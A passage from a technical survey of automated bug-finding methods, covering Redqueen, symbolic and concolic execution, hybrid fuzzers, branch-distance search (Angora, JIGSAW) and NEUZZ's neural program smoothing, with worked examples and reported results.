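1. It runs the program once on the input "TestSeedInput" and records the values in every comparison.
2. It sees the program compare "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR".
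3. It finds "TestSeed" in the input and replaces it, which gives "MAGICHDRInput".
4. It runs the program on the new input to check whether it reaches new code.

Redqueen also tries the numbers just above and just below the recorded value, because the program may test for "less than" or "greater than" instead of equality. It reverses the order of the bytes where necessary and tries a few other common encodings, such as writing a number as decimal digits.

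This works poorly if the recorded value appears in many places. For example, the smallest valid disk image for the ext4 file system is 64 KB and consists mostly of zeros, so a comparison involving a zero could correspond to more than 60,000 positions. Redqueen reduces this number by first replacing as many bytes as it can with random ones without changing the program's coverage. This step typically takes a few hundred runs, but Redqueen does it only once for each new input in the queue. The ordinary fuzzing runs, which are far more numerous, don't include the extra analysis.

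A checksum is a number computed from the rest of a file so that a program can detect damage. Almost every mutation makes the stored checksum wrong, so the program rejects the file before the fuzzer can explore further. Redqueen looks for comparisons that behave like checksum tests and temporarily replaces them with tests that always succeed. After it finds an interesting input, it repairs the checksums and runs the original program to confirm the result.

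When one checksum covers another, the inner one has to be repaired first. Aschermann and colleagues use the input "01234567abcdefghRQ", in which the first eight bytes should contain the sum of all the bytes after them, and the next eight should contain the sum of the last two. The codes for R and Q are 82 and 81, so the second checksum should be 163. Before any repair, the first should be 967, but writing 163 into the second field changes that to 326. Redqueen therefore repairs the inner checksum, runs the program again to read the new value for the outer one, and then writes 326 there.

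The program computes the checksum in this example, so the fuzzer needs no information about the algorithm. It only has to identify which input bytes the program compares with the result.

Aschermann and colleagues tested Redqueen on LAVA-M, a set of programs with 2,265 listed bugs that researchers had planted. Redqueen found all but two of the listed bugs, plus 335 that were not on the list. Planted bugs may be easier for this method to find than ordinary ones, so its results on real software are more informative. It found 65 new bugs in real software, 10 in two Linux file system drivers and 55 in 16 other programs and libraries. On a set of standard GNU tools, it reached the same coverage 2 to 200 times faster than laf-intel and another AFL-based fuzzer.

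AFL++ has its own version of the method, in which the CmpLog feature stores the values from the last 256 executions of each comparison in a table that the fuzzer can read. Fioraldi and colleagues also made the random replacement step reject changes that slow the program to less than half its speed, which can happen when a size field receives a huge value. If the fuzzer repeatedly fails to pass a comparison, it tries that comparison less often. In their broader tests of fuzzing methods, each method helped on some programs and hurt on others.

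These results weaken the claim that programs have nothing comparable to a gradient. When a program compares a value taken directly from the input with another value, the fuzzer can copy that other value into the input and get the exact answer, whereas a gradient would give only a direction. Copying fails when the program combines several input values before the comparison.

### Solving for a path

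Consider a program that reads two whole numbers, x and y:

```
if x > 10:
    z = x + 2*y
    if z == 100:
        crash()
```

If x and y are 32-bit numbers, fewer than one random pair in four billion causes the crash. Splitting the second comparison by byte would help, but copying 100 into the input may not. With x = 11 and y = 4, for example, the program compares 19 with 100, but 19 appears nowhere in the input, so there is no matching value to replace.

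Symbolic execution handles this by keeping x and y as unknowns. It represents z as x + 2y and collects the conditions an input must satisfy to follow each path. The conjunction of a path's conditions is its path constraint. A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy such conditions or proves that none exist.

Concolic execution combines this with an ordinary run. It runs the program on an actual input, records the path constraint, reverses one condition and solves for an input that takes the other branch. The name joins "concrete" and "symbolic". The example takes three runs:

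| Run | Input | Path constraint | Conditions to solve next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 3, y = 4 | x ≤ 10 | x > 10 |
| 2 | x = 11, y = 4 | x > 10 and x + 2y ≠ 100 | x > 10 and x + 2y = 100 |
| 3 | x = 20, y = 40 | x > 10 and x + 2y = 100 | None, because the program crashed |

Many other pairs meet the last set of conditions, and any of them would cause the crash. The search took three runs and two solver calls. Counting only the runs would leave out the solver's time, which may be much longer than the program's.

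Cadar, Dunbar and Engler's *KLEE* describes a tool that uses symbolic execution from the start instead of following one actual input. When both sides of a branch are possible, KLEE copies the program's state, adds the branch condition to one copy and the opposite condition to the other, and continues exploring both. At the end of a path, it solves the conditions collected along it to produce a test file that a person can run on the original program.

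KLEE also checks operations that could fail. At each division, for example, it calls the solver to find out whether the divisor can be zero on the current path. In the earlier example, which divides 100 by n − 7, KLEE can therefore find the crash the first time it reaches the division.

Cadar and colleagues tested KLEE on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands. The tests it generated covered more than 90% of the lines in each program on average. Together, these tests, generated in about 89 hours, exceeded the line coverage of the developers' own test suite, built over fifteen years, by 16.8%. Across 452 programs, KLEE found 56 serious bugs, including three in Coreutils that people had missed for more than 15 years.

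Microsoft developed a concolic tool called SAGE for programs that read files. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar explain in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* that it starts with a well-formed file, records one run and reverses the collected conditions one by one, so a run with 1,000 conditions can lead to as many as 1,000 new inputs. Early in its development, SAGE found more than 30 new bugs in large Windows applications. They also report that it detected a known flaw in the handling of animated cursor files that extensive black-box fuzzing and static analysis had missed. SAGE had no specific knowledge of the file format.

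Microsoft later used SAGE on a much larger scale. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, report more than 500 machine-years of use between 2007 and 2013. They credit SAGE's method with a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. This is strong evidence that constraint solving can find bugs in large commercial programs, but it doesn't show how many bugs other fuzzers would have found with the same computing time.

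### Path explosion and hard constraints

The number of paths can double with every independent branch, and this growth is known as path explosion. Molnar's "bad!" program has four letter tests, which give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a solver can easily work through all of them. A program with 40 such tests has about 1.1 trillion combinations. Loops add more paths, because each possible number of passes can produce a different one.

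The number of paths can grow very large even in small programs. Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on Coreutils with a memory limit of 1 GB and recorded the maximum number of program states it held at once for each program. This maximum averaged 51,385 across all the programs and was highest for hostid, at 95,982. KLEE shares memory between similar states and uses rules of thumb to choose which state to continue, but it still leaves many paths unexplored in a large program.

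Each path also needs a solver. Cadar and colleagues found that solving constraints almost always took more time than everything else KLEE did. Solving these constraints is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. KLEE reduces the work by simplifying expressions, reusing earlier answers and removing conditions that don't affect the current query. For example, to check whether i can equal 20, it needs the conditions i < j and j < 20 but can ignore a separate condition on k. These measures help with ordinary code, but some constraints remain hard to solve.

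A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a short string of bits, and is designed to make it hard to find an input that produces a given string. No efficient way to do this is known. If a program crashes only when the hash of its input equals a particular value, a solver would have to find an input with that hash. Copying the value into the file wouldn't help, because the program would hash the copy too. By contrast, with an ordinary checksum stored in the file, a fuzzer can choose the contents first and fill in the checksum afterwards.

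A symbolic tool also needs an accurate description of everything that affects the path, including the operating system and library functions as well as the program's own instructions. Concolic execution can reduce this difficulty by using the actual value from the recorded run when an expression is too complicated. This simplifies the solver's task, but the solver may miss inputs for which that value would be different.

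A solver can produce an input that meets every condition on a chosen path, but unlike a backward pass, it has no reliable limit on how long it will take.

### Hybrid fuzzers and language models

Hybrid fuzzers combine a fuzzer, which passes easy branches quickly, with a solver, which can pass some branches that would take a fuzzer years. In the program with x and y, random mutation will soon find an x greater than 10, so the solver is needed only for x + 2y = 100. Once the solver has found suitable values for x and y, the fuzzer can mutate the rest of the input and explore the code behind the test.

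Driller runs AFL until AFL stops finding new behaviour. It then traces the inputs in AFL's queue with concolic execution, solves for branches that AFL has not taken, and adds the solutions to the queue as new inputs. This limits path explosion because the solver starts from paths the fuzzer has already found instead of enumerating every path from the beginning.

Later hybrids speed up the symbolic part. QSYM runs much of the program directly on the processor and tracks symbolic expressions only where needed. If the full path constraint is too hard to solve, QSYM can solve only the last condition and test whether the resulting input works. SymCC builds symbolic tracking into the program when compiling it, so it doesn't have to interpret each instruction during the run, which is slow.

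Fioraldi and colleagues cite tests by Shoshitaishvili and others in which fuzzing assisted by symbolic execution found almost three times as many vulnerabilities as symbolic execution alone. This supports combining the methods but doesn't show how much the solver adds to a good fuzzer. Redqueen provides some evidence that methods that need less computation can do part of the solver's job. On the GNU tools, it reached equal coverage 5 to 5,000 times faster than KLEE and VUzzer, a fuzzer that tracks how input bytes move through a program. Its advantage was probably greatest on simple comparisons, since value copying can't generally solve a condition like x + 2y = 100.

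A language-model agent can search a program by reading the source code, forming a hypothesis about a missing check, writing an input to test it and running the program. It may recognise a file format or a familiar programming mistake that edge coverage doesn't reveal. It can also be wrong about the code, so it still needs a crash or another observable fault to confirm the bug. It can supply a fuzzer with seeds, or use a fuzzer to search around a promising input.

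### The cost of each new discovery

Running a fuzzer on more machines speeds it up, but the number of new bugs it finds grows much more slowly than the number of machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this by running AFL and LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs. Their experiments used more than four years of processor time.

With 512 times as many inputs per minute, LibFuzzer could find in less than a minute the same number of bugs that had previously taken almost six hours. But finding one more bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. As the number of machines grew exponentially, the number of additional bugs and newly covered edges grew only about linearly. On the largest group of programs, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 98% of the variation.

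A simple probability model shows how this can happen. Suppose each input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ. The expected number of different bugs after n random inputs is

S(n) = [1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] + [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ] + …

with one term for each bug. If four bugs have probabilities of one in 10,000, one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million, a million inputs will almost certainly find the first two. They have a 63% chance of finding the third, but less than a 10% chance of finding the fourth. Reaching a 63% chance for the fourth takes ten million inputs. Each further bug in this series needs ten times as many inputs as the one before, while repeating the earlier discoveries becomes ten times faster.

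The result depends on how rare the remaining bugs are. If they all had the same probability, a tenfold increase in inputs could find most of them at once. Böhme and Falk's measurements suggest that real programs have bugs with a wide range of probabilities. The model fits a black-box fuzzer better than it fits AFL, because AFL changes its probabilities each time it adds a seed to the queue.

Some programs did worse than the general pattern. On Wireshark, a network analysis program, 64 machines would have reached the same coverage in 45 minutes as eight. On another program, libxml2, coverage jumped during a longer run, which a straight line based on the early results would not have predicted. Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of more machines by rescaling the times from existing runs, and assumed that machines could share their finds without delay. Real parallel fuzzing would therefore be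 somewhat less efficient than they estimated.

At the time of Böhme and Falk's study, Google was continuously fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. It had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. The study's result implies that, even at this scale, adding more machines becomes a poor way to find the next bug.

Their result applies when the fuzzer stays the same, but a new method can make a rare bug much easier to reach. In the earlier example with a 1,000-byte file, splitting the four-byte comparison cut the average search from about 4.3 billion runs to about one million, which saves as much time as using 4,200 times as many machines.

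## Numerical search on a program's branch conditions

Another way to get past a branch is to measure how far an input is from satisfying the branch's condition, then change the input to reduce that distance. This gives a program something like a network's gradient, but for one condition at a time. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1970s.

### Why coverage has no slope

As a function of the input, edge coverage is flat almost everywhere and jumps where a branch condition changes outcome. If a program tests whether x is greater than 500, every x up to 500 takes the same edge. Coverage changes only when x reaches 501, and by then the search has already found the new branch.

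A network made of ReLUs also branches, once at every unit. Written as code, a ReLU that receives the number s looks like this:

```
if s > 0:
    out = s
else:
    out = 0
```

The output is exactly 0 at zero and below and slightly more than 0 just above zero, so crossing the boundary between the two branches changes the slope but causes no jump. By contrast, if an ordinary program sets `out = 1` in the first branch and `out = 0` in the second, its output is flat on both sides and jumps by 1 at the boundary.

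This difference determines how wrong a gradient can be. Suppose s is 0.003 and a small change to the input lowers it by 0.005. The gradient predicts that the ReLU's output will fall to −0.002, but it stops at 0, so the error is 0.002. The error at a ReLU can't exceed the change in s, so it shrinks as the steps get smaller. In the ordinary program, the same change shifts the output by 1, but the gradient predicts no change. A smaller step doesn't reduce this error if it still crosses the boundary.

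A network also performs the same multiplications and additions on every input and always produces the same kind of loss, so small changes to a ReLU network's input usually still provide useful information for the search. The gradient can still vanish, for example where many units output zero or where a defence masks it. In a program, by contrast, a branch can lead to entirely different code, such as an error message on one side and an image decoder on the other, with no common quantity to compare.

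### Branch distance

Programs contain numbers that change gradually. When a program tests whether x is greater than 500, it has both values available, and the gap between them shrinks as x rises toward 500. The test produces only "true" or "false", but a tool can add instructions that record the gap first.

The branch distance of an input is zero if the condition is true and otherwise a positive number that measures how far the input is from making the condition true. The rules below compute this distance for whole numbers. The rules for comparisons and for "and" follow *JIGSAW*, a tool by Chen, Wang and colleagues for solving branch conditions.

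| Condition | Branch distance |
|---|---|
| a = b | The absolute difference between a and b |
| a < b | a − b + 1, or 0 if that is negative |
| a ≤ b | a − b, or 0 if that is negative |
| a ≠ b | 1 if a and b are equal, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | The distance of A plus the distance of B |
| A or B | The smaller of the two distances |

For "x > 8 and x < 13", x = 20 has a distance of 0 for the first part and 20 − 13 + 1 = 8 for the second, so its total is 8. If the condition were "x > 8 or x < 13", the distance would be 0, because the first part is true. JIGSAW handles "or" by searching for a solution to each alternative separately. It handles "not" by reversing the comparison, so "not a < b" becomes "a ≥ b".

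The following condition shows how a search can use the distance:

```
if 3*x + y == 1000:
    crash()
```

The search starts from x = 10 and y = 20, where the left side is 50 and the distance is 950. Running the program with x = 11 gives a distance of 947, and with x = 10 and y = 21 it gives 949. The distance therefore falls by 3 for each unit of x and by 1 for each unit of y. At that rate, x can rise by 316 whole units before the left side passes 1,000. At x = 326 the left side is 998 and the distance is 2, and raising y to 22 brings the distance to 0.

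The search takes five runs, including the first, while random guessing would need about 4.3 billion on average if x and y are 32-bit numbers. Copying the compared value into the input fails here, as it did for x + 2y = 100. A search that goes one unit further, to x = 327, overshoots to 1,001 and can finish by lowering y to 19.

The distance can be calculated only if the program reaches the condition. In the earlier example with x > 10 and then x + 2y = 100, a run with x = 3 never reaches the second test. Testing tools therefore often combine two measures, which Feldt (2015) defines in lecture slides on software testing. The approach level is how close the run came to executing the wanted condition, and the branch distance is how close the condition was to giving the right result. With x = 3, the search first has to reduce the distance for x > 10, which is 8.

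### Hashes and flags

Now replace the left side of the condition with a cryptographic hash of x and y that returns a 32-bit number:

```
if hash(x, y) == 1000:
    crash()
```

A tool can still calculate the distance, but a search that follows it does no better than random guessing. The distance might be 3 billion at x = 10 and 200 million at x = 11, yet the second input is no closer to a solution. Even finding an input whose hash is 1,001, with a distance of 1, does not help the tool find an input whose hash is 1,000.

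A Boolean flag, a variable that holds only true or false, removes the guidance in a different way:

```
ok = (3*x + y == 1000)
if ok:
    crash()
```

The arithmetic is as simple as before, but the branch now tests only the flag, so every wrong pair has a distance of 1, whether the sum is 50 or 999. Hill climbing moves to a better neighbouring input until there is none. McMinn's 2004 survey, *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, explains that hill climbing stops on such plateaus because every neighbour has the same score.

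With this flag, unlike the hash, the useful number is still available one line earlier in the program. A tool that traces how the program calculated the flag can use the distance for 3x + y = 1000 instead. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a program tests whether x > 8 and then calls a function that returns true if x < 13. Their tool follows the calculation into the function and recovers both comparisons.

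The search is harder when a flag summarises many tests. Suppose a loop checks 100 bytes and sets a flag to false if any of them is odd. A typical random input has about 50 odd bytes. Making one of them even leaves the flag false and reaches no new code, because the loop has already processed both odd and even bytes. Neither the flag nor edge coverage shows that the input has improved, although a count of the odd bytes would.

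### Early numerical searches

In *Automatic Generation of Floating-Point Test Data*, Miller and Spooner (1976) proposed using numerical maximisation to find test inputs for programs that calculate with decimal fractions. They suggested that it could save much of the time and storage that symbolic execution needs, and demonstrated it on a matrix factorisation routine and a sorting method. In a review of search-based software testing, Cohen dates the field to this paper and notes that the idea did not reappear until Bogdan Korel's work a decade later.

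*Automated Software Test Data Generation* (Korel, 1990) explains how the 1976 method worked. A person first chose values for all inputs that were not floating-point numbers. The path was then rewritten as a program without branches, and a numerical method searched for inputs that made one function positive, which was possible only if every condition on the path was true. Korel knew of no working test generator that used the method.

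Korel's own method runs the original program and handles one condition at a time. The tester chooses a path, and the tool starts from a random input. When the program leaves the path, the tool calculates a distance for the condition where this happened and tries to reduce it as follows:

1. Raise and lower one input variable by a small amount, running the program each time.
2. If either change reduces the distance, keep moving in that direction with larger steps.
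3. If a step leaves the part of the path already completed, try a smaller one.
4. When the variable brings no further improvement, go on to the next variable, and return to the first after the last.

Korel demonstrated this on a program that finds the smallest and largest of selected elements in an array of 100 numbers. Three inputs, low, step and high, determine which elements the program reads. The chosen path requires the second element read to equal the first, the third to be smaller, and the program to stop after the third. At the start, each element equals its position in the array, low is 39, step is 12 and high is 93, so the program reads the values 39, 51, 63 and so on.

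The value 51 is larger than 39, so the program leaves the path at its first test. The search raises the first element from 39 to 139, which satisfies that test but makes 51 too small for the next one. It then lowers the first element to 51, so the two values are equal. Next it lowers the third element from 63 to −37, and finally lowers high to 67 so that the program stops in time.

This took 497 runs when the tool tried the variables in a fixed order, starting with the array elements. Most runs changed elements that had no effect on the condition. For the last condition, the tool made 200 useless runs, two for each element, before it tried the variable `high`. Korel then recorded which inputs influenced each condition and tried only those, starting with the ones that affected the fewest earlier conditions. This reduced the total to 21 runs. This is only one small example, but it shows that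 knowing which inputs affect a condition can matter as much as knowing which way to change them.

Some conditions have no natural distance. For example, a program that follows a chain of linked records may test whether an address is null, but no address is usefully "nearer" to null than another. For such conditions, Korel's method tries the possibilities in turn, such as null, an existing record or a new one, and backtracks if a choice makes a later condition impossible to satisfy.

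A numerical search can also get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the distance worse although a solution exists elsewhere. McMinn describes several remedies. The simplest is to restart from different inputs. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input, with probability

p = e^(−δ/t),

where δ is how much worse it is and t is a "temperature" that the search gradually lowers. If a change makes the distance worse by 2, the search accepts it with a probability of about 82% when t is 10, but only about 2% when t is 0.5. Genetic algorithms, another remedy, keep a whole population of inputs and combine parts of the better ones.

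### Angora

*Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) built numerical search into a fuzzer. It selects a branch that it has not yet taken and searches from an input that reached the opposite branch. It finds which bytes to change by taint tracking, which follows each input byte through the program's calculations and records the conditions it affects.

The Angora paper gives the example of a program that reads at least 1,032 bytes and then tests whether i² − 2j is greater than 0. Angora uses taint tracking to find that only bytes 1,024 to 1,031 affect the condition, so it can leave the rest of the file unchanged. Angora also finds that the program uses these eight bytes as two 32-bit numbers, i and j. This grouping matters because adding 1 to one byte can change the number by 1, 256, 65,536 or about 16.8 million, depending on the byte's position.

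Angora then estimates the gradient by finite differences. To make i² − 2j greater than 0, it lowers f = 2j − i² until f is negative. Suppose i = 3 and j = 50, so f is 91. Raising i to 4 gives 84, and raising j to 51 instead gives 93. The estimated rates are −7 and +2, so the search raises i and lowers j. If i reaches 11 and j is no higher than 50, f is at most −21 and the program takes the new branch.

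Estimating each rate requires another run of the program. A change can make the program take a different branch earlier and never reach the condition. Angora then tries a change of −1 instead of +1. If that fails too, it sets the rate to zero and does not change that value during the step. When every rate is zero, it picks new values at random and starts again.

Chen and Chen point out two differences from training a neural network. A network has a formula for its gradient, while Angora can only observe the result of each run. A network's function is also continuous, while most variables in a program are discrete. However, the search doesn't have to find the lowest possible value, because any input that makes the condition true is good enough.

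The method also doesn't need a simple formula. Chen and Chen give the example of a program that approximates a logarithm with a long polynomial. A constraint solver would have great difficulty with the polynomial, but numerical search can solve the condition easily because the polynomial's value rises steadily with x.

In tests on the LAVA-M programs with planted bugs, Angora ran for up to five hours on one processor core per program. It found 1,572 of the 2,265 listed bugs and 103 that were not on the list, while AFL found 10 in total. Redqueen, which copies compared values into the input and estimates no gradient, found all but two of the listed bugs in its own tests, so Angora's result is weaker evidence for gradients than it appears.

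Chen and Chen also ran Angora and AFL for five hours on eight widely used open-source programs. Angora found 175 different crashes and AFL found 41. Angora covered more lines of code in all eight, from 2% more in an image decoder to 127% more in jhead, a program that reads data stored in photographs. But numerical search is not the only difference between the two fuzzers. Angora also treats a branch as new when the program reaches it through a different series of function calls. When Chen and Chen tested Angora on a program named `file`, it found six crashes with this feature on and none with it off.

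To isolate the effect of the search method, Chen and Chen also gave Angora the inputs that AFL had produced and ran it for two hours with each of three methods for changing the bytes. The table shows the percentage of branch conditions that each method solved.

| Program | Gradient descent | Copied values and random changes | Lead of gradient descent over copied values | Random changes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
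| xmlwf | 97.0 | 81.4 | 15.6 | 77.4 |
| nm | 80.2 | 66.4 | 13.8 | 57.5 |
| file | 87.1 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 63.5 |
| jhead | 97.6 | 87.1 | 10.5 | 86.9 |
| djpeg | 78.3 | 73.6 | 4.7 | 66.1 |
| size | 54.3 | 52.4 | 1.9 | 44.1 |
| objdump | 56.3 | 54.9 | 1.4 | 47.0 |
| readpng | 24.5 | 23.7 | 0.8 | 19.9 |

Gradient descent solved the most conditions in every program, so the estimated direction helped, but most of the conditions it solved didn't need a gradient. Its lead over copied values ranged from 0.8 to 15.6 percentage points and was less than 2 in three of the eight programs. Random changes alone solved more than 40% of the conditions in seven programs, probably in part because they also ran inside Angora and could use its taint tracking.

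### JIGSAW

Angora runs the whole program to test each change, even if it needs the result of only one comparison. JIGSAW, published in 2022, instead uses symbolic execution to collect the conditions on a path and compiles each comparison into a small function that returns the branch distance. It then searches these functions with the same kind of finite-difference method as Angora, without running the program or writing an input file.

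Compiling a function takes much longer than running it, so JIGSAW reuses functions where it can. For example, the conditions a > 10 and b > 20 make the same comparison with different numbers, so one function can check both if it takes the numbers as arguments. On 20,000 sets of conditions from readelf, a program that displays the structure of executable files, reuse raised the number of inputs tested per second from 229,000 to 747,000.

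Solving a branch's own condition may not be enough, because the new input can fail an earlier condition that depends on the same bytes. JIGSAW therefore solves the branch's own condition first and then reduces the sum of the distances for all related conditions. It rejects any change that makes a satisfied condition false.

Chen and colleagues tested this on about 10 million sets of conditions from 14 programs. To collect them, they ran AFL on each program for 48 hours and recorded the conditions needed to reverse each branch on the resulting paths. Some sets had no solution.

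Z3, a widely used constraint solver, solved 50.1% of the sets of conditions within 60 seconds each. JIGSAW solved 47.0% with up to a million trials each, or about 94% as many as Z3. When the tools had to satisfy only the last condition in each set, JIGSAW solved about 99% as many as Z3. Most of the conditions that a solver could handle in these programs therefore also had a slope that a simple search could follow.

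JIGSAW also tested an average of 637,200 inputs per second on one processor core, 373 times as many as Angora on the same machine. With time limits that let JIGSAW and Z3 each solve about 94% of what Z3 could solve in a minute, JIGSAW reversed 589 branches per second and Z3 reversed 41. Yices2, another solver, averaged 204 branches per second but beat JIGSAW on three of the 14 programs.

These figures don't show how much of the speed came from the gradient, because Chen and colleagues did not compare gradient search with random changes to the inputs of the same compiled functions. Testing hundreds of thousands of inputs per second would help a random search too, although it would still need nearly two hours on average to find one specific 32-bit value.

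The conditions that JIGSAW failed to solve often included division, remainders or exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit. Suppose a program divides x by 1,000, discards the fraction and tests whether the result is 7. The result is 0 at x = 99, 100 and 101, so the estimated rate of change at 100 is zero. Any x from 7,000 to 7,999 would pass the test, but changing x by 1 is too little to show that x should increase. A larger change would help here, but no step size would help if the condition tested a hash of x.

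JIGSAW also can't detect when a condition has no solution. Z3 can often prove this quickly, but a numerical search continues until it reaches its limit.

Chen and colleagues then built JIGSAW into a full testing tool and used it to try to reverse every branch on the paths of a fixed set of inputs to five programs. This took a total of about 15 hours, compared with 315 hours for the same tool with Z3 and 648 hours for Angora. Total code coverage differed by less than 1%.

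The advantage was much smaller in ordinary fuzzing. After 24 hours on 16 programs from FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, JIGSAW had covered more code than the version with Z3 on nine programs and less on seven. One reason was that the fuzzer sent JIGSAW too few branches to solve, so it was idle most of the time. Another was that it could not track some effects of the input, such as calculations with fractions or data that passed through another file.

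### A direction for one condition at a time

These results show that programs can offer something comparable to a gradient. Many branch conditions compare numbers that change gradually with the input, and a tool can estimate their rates of change without a formula or a constraint solver. But this provides more limited guidance than a network's gradient does.

The method is limited by the number of runs it needs. A backward pass computes the rates of change for all input coordinates at once, whereas finite differences need another run for each value. A condition that depends on two numbers, such as Angora's example, needs only a few runs, but a checksum that covers 1,000 bytes would need about a thousand for one estimate. The method works well on programs largely because, as Chen and Chen observe, most conditions depend on only a few bytes.

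Each distance also applies to a single condition. A loss can guide the search to a wrong label, but a program may have thousands of branches, and satisfying one condition only takes the search to the next. Liu, You and colleagues (2022) note that gradient-based fuzzers model only mathematical relations between the parts of an input and leave other kinds to random changes. For example, a file format may require one section to define a name before another uses it, and no obvious number measures how close a file is to meeting that rule.

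Taking a new branch also doesn't necessarily cause a failure. For some faults, the search can measure how close an input is to the failure itself. In the earlier program that divides 100 by n − 7, a tool can add a test for whether the divisor is zero, which makes the branch distance the absolute value of n − 7. An input of n = 10 has a distance of 3, and the search can reduce that distance to zero, where the program crashes. This works only if someone has expressed the fault as a numerical condition, whereas a classifier's logits provide a similar measure for every wrong label.

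The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. Programs often give the search a direction, but it usually leads only to the next branch, and it disappears wherever the program reduces its numbers to a hash or a flag.

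## NEUZZ and neural program smoothing

Branch distance gives a search a direction for one condition at a time, and estimating that direction takes extra runs of the program. The fuzzer NEUZZ instead uses a method called neural program smoothing. It builds a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the program with a smooth function, and uses the surrogate's gradient in place of the one the program lacks. One backward pass through the network gives a rate of change for every byte of the input, as it does for every pixel of an image.

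### Smoothing a jump

Smoothing replaces a function's value at each point with a weighted average of its values nearby. Mathematicians call this operation convolution, and write it as

smoothed f(x) = ∫ f(a) g(x − a) da,

where g is the kernel, the function that sets the weights. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama (2010), in *Smooth Interpretation*, use the bell curve of the normal distribution as the kernel. Its standard deviation β determines how far the average reaches. The result is the same as adding random noise to the input, running the program, and averaging the output over all possible noise.

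Suppose a program returns 1 if x > 500 and 0 otherwise. At x = 300 it returns 0, and small changes to x make no difference. With β = 100, the smoothed version returns about 0.02 at 300, 0.16 at 400, 0.5 at 500 and 0.84 at 600, so a search starting at 300 has a slope to follow. With β = 10, the value at 300 is about 10⁻⁸⁹, which is too small to guide the search. But a wide kernel can flatten a narrow target. If the program instead tests whether a whole number x equals 1,000, the smoothed result with β = 100 never rises above about 0.004.

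The same method works with several inputs. In an example from Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, a program sets z to 0 and then subtracts 2 if x₁ and x₂ are both positive. A search for the lowest z that starts at (−1, −1) finds z = 0 everywhere nearby. With β = 1, the smoothed z is about −0.05 at (−1, −1) and −0.19 at (−0.5, −0.5), so it decreases toward the region where both inputs are positive.

### Calculating the average symbolically

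An exact average would require running the program on every possible input. Averaging over a random sample is easier, but Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama reject it because no known sampling method is guaranteed to include the runs that matter. If a thousand noisy inputs all take the same branch, the average of their outputs is as flat as the original function.

Their method, smooth interpretation, instead runs the program on a whole probability distribution:

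1. Start with a normal distribution centred on the input.
2. At each branch, calculate the probability of each side and follow both, dividing the distribution between them.
3. At each assignment, calculate how it changes the distribution.
4. Where two branches rejoin, mix their distributions in proportion to their probabilities.
5. At the end, return the average output.

The distributions soon become too complicated to represent exactly, so the method approximates them with mixtures of normal distributions. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama used the method to choose the constants in programs that control a gear shift, a thermostat and a wheel. A standard numerical search found good values with smoothing but failed without it. *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly* (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2011) describes a later version that has derivatives of every order at every input.

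These methods rely on symbolic analysis, which has difficulty with large programs. A branch inside a loop can divide the input space into exponentially many regions with jumps between them, so smoothing runs into the same path explosion as symbolic execution. The language in *Smooth Interpretation* also has only real-valued variables, while a file parser uses memory addresses, library functions and the operating system. She et al. conclude that symbolic smoothing takes too much computation for real software. They tested NEUZZ on ten programs averaging 47,546 lines of code.

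### Training a network to imitate the program

NEUZZ trains a network to predict which edges the program will take on a given input, rather than calculating the average. It relies on the network's predictions changing gradually between training inputs. The fuzzer needs only edge coverage for this, so it remains a grey-box method.

Dongdong She and colleagues illustrate the purpose of smoothing with a program that calculates 3^(a+b) and has a bug in the branch for results between 1 and 2. An input reaches the bug only if a + b is between 0 and about 0.63. Suppose AFL has found inputs with sums above and below this range. Random changes may keep missing the range, and the program's coverage doesn't change as an input gets closer to it. A network trained on these inputs can turn the sudden change in coverage into a gradual one, so the search can follow the slope from one side toward the other.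 If the search jumps over the range, the new run is added to the training data, which can help the network fit the boundary more closely.

A tool could handle this example without a neural network, because 3^(a+b) already changes gradually and can be used to calculate a branch distance. But the tool would have to add instructions at the condition and find out which input bytes affect it, whereas a surrogate network could learn about many branches at once from coverage alone.

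She et al. generated the training data by running AFL for an hour on one processor core, which produced about 2,000 inputs per program on average. They kept files up to 10 KB, padded shorter ones with zeros, and held back one input in six to test the network.

AFL's coverage table has 65,536 entries, but most are useless for training. NEUZZ drops edges that no training input took. It also merges edges that always occur together, since strongly correlated labels can prevent the network from reaching a low loss. This leaves about 4,000 labels on average. NEUZZ repeats both steps before each retraining, so it can separate merged edges if a new input takes one without the other.

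The network has one hidden layer of 4,096 units. For each remaining edge it produces a number p between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the program takes that edge. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where the sum covers all n edges and y is 1 if the program took the edge and 0 if it didn't. For example, if the program took one edge but not another, and the network predicted 0.9 and 0.2, the two terms are 0.105 and 0.223 and the loss is about 0.16.

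Training took less than two minutes per program on a GPU and under 20 minutes on a CPU. On the four programs used for tuning, larger networks with 8,192 units per layer or three hidden layers led to fewer new edges, which She and colleagues attribute to overfitting and more difficult training.

The network predicted about 95% of the labels correctly on held-out test inputs, but this doesn't show that its gradients are accurate. If only 1% of inputs take an edge, a network that always predicts "no" for that edge is right 99% of the time. For 10 KB files, the network also has nearly 60 million weights and fewer than 2,000 training inputs. If a byte is zero in every training file, for example, training leaves that byte's weights at their random starting values, so the gradient for that byte contains no information about the program.

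### How NEUZZ uses the gradient

NEUZZ picks a seed and one of the network's outputs, which stands for an edge. A backward pass then gives the rate at which that output changes with each byte. The search continues as follows:

1. Rank the bytes by the absolute value of their rates and select a small group from the top.
2. Move each byte in the group in the direction of its rate's sign, by 1, then 2, and so on up to 255. A byte that reaches 0 or 255 stays there.
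3. Do the same in the opposite direction.
4. Select a larger group and repeat steps 2 and 3. The group's size grows exponentially over ten rounds.
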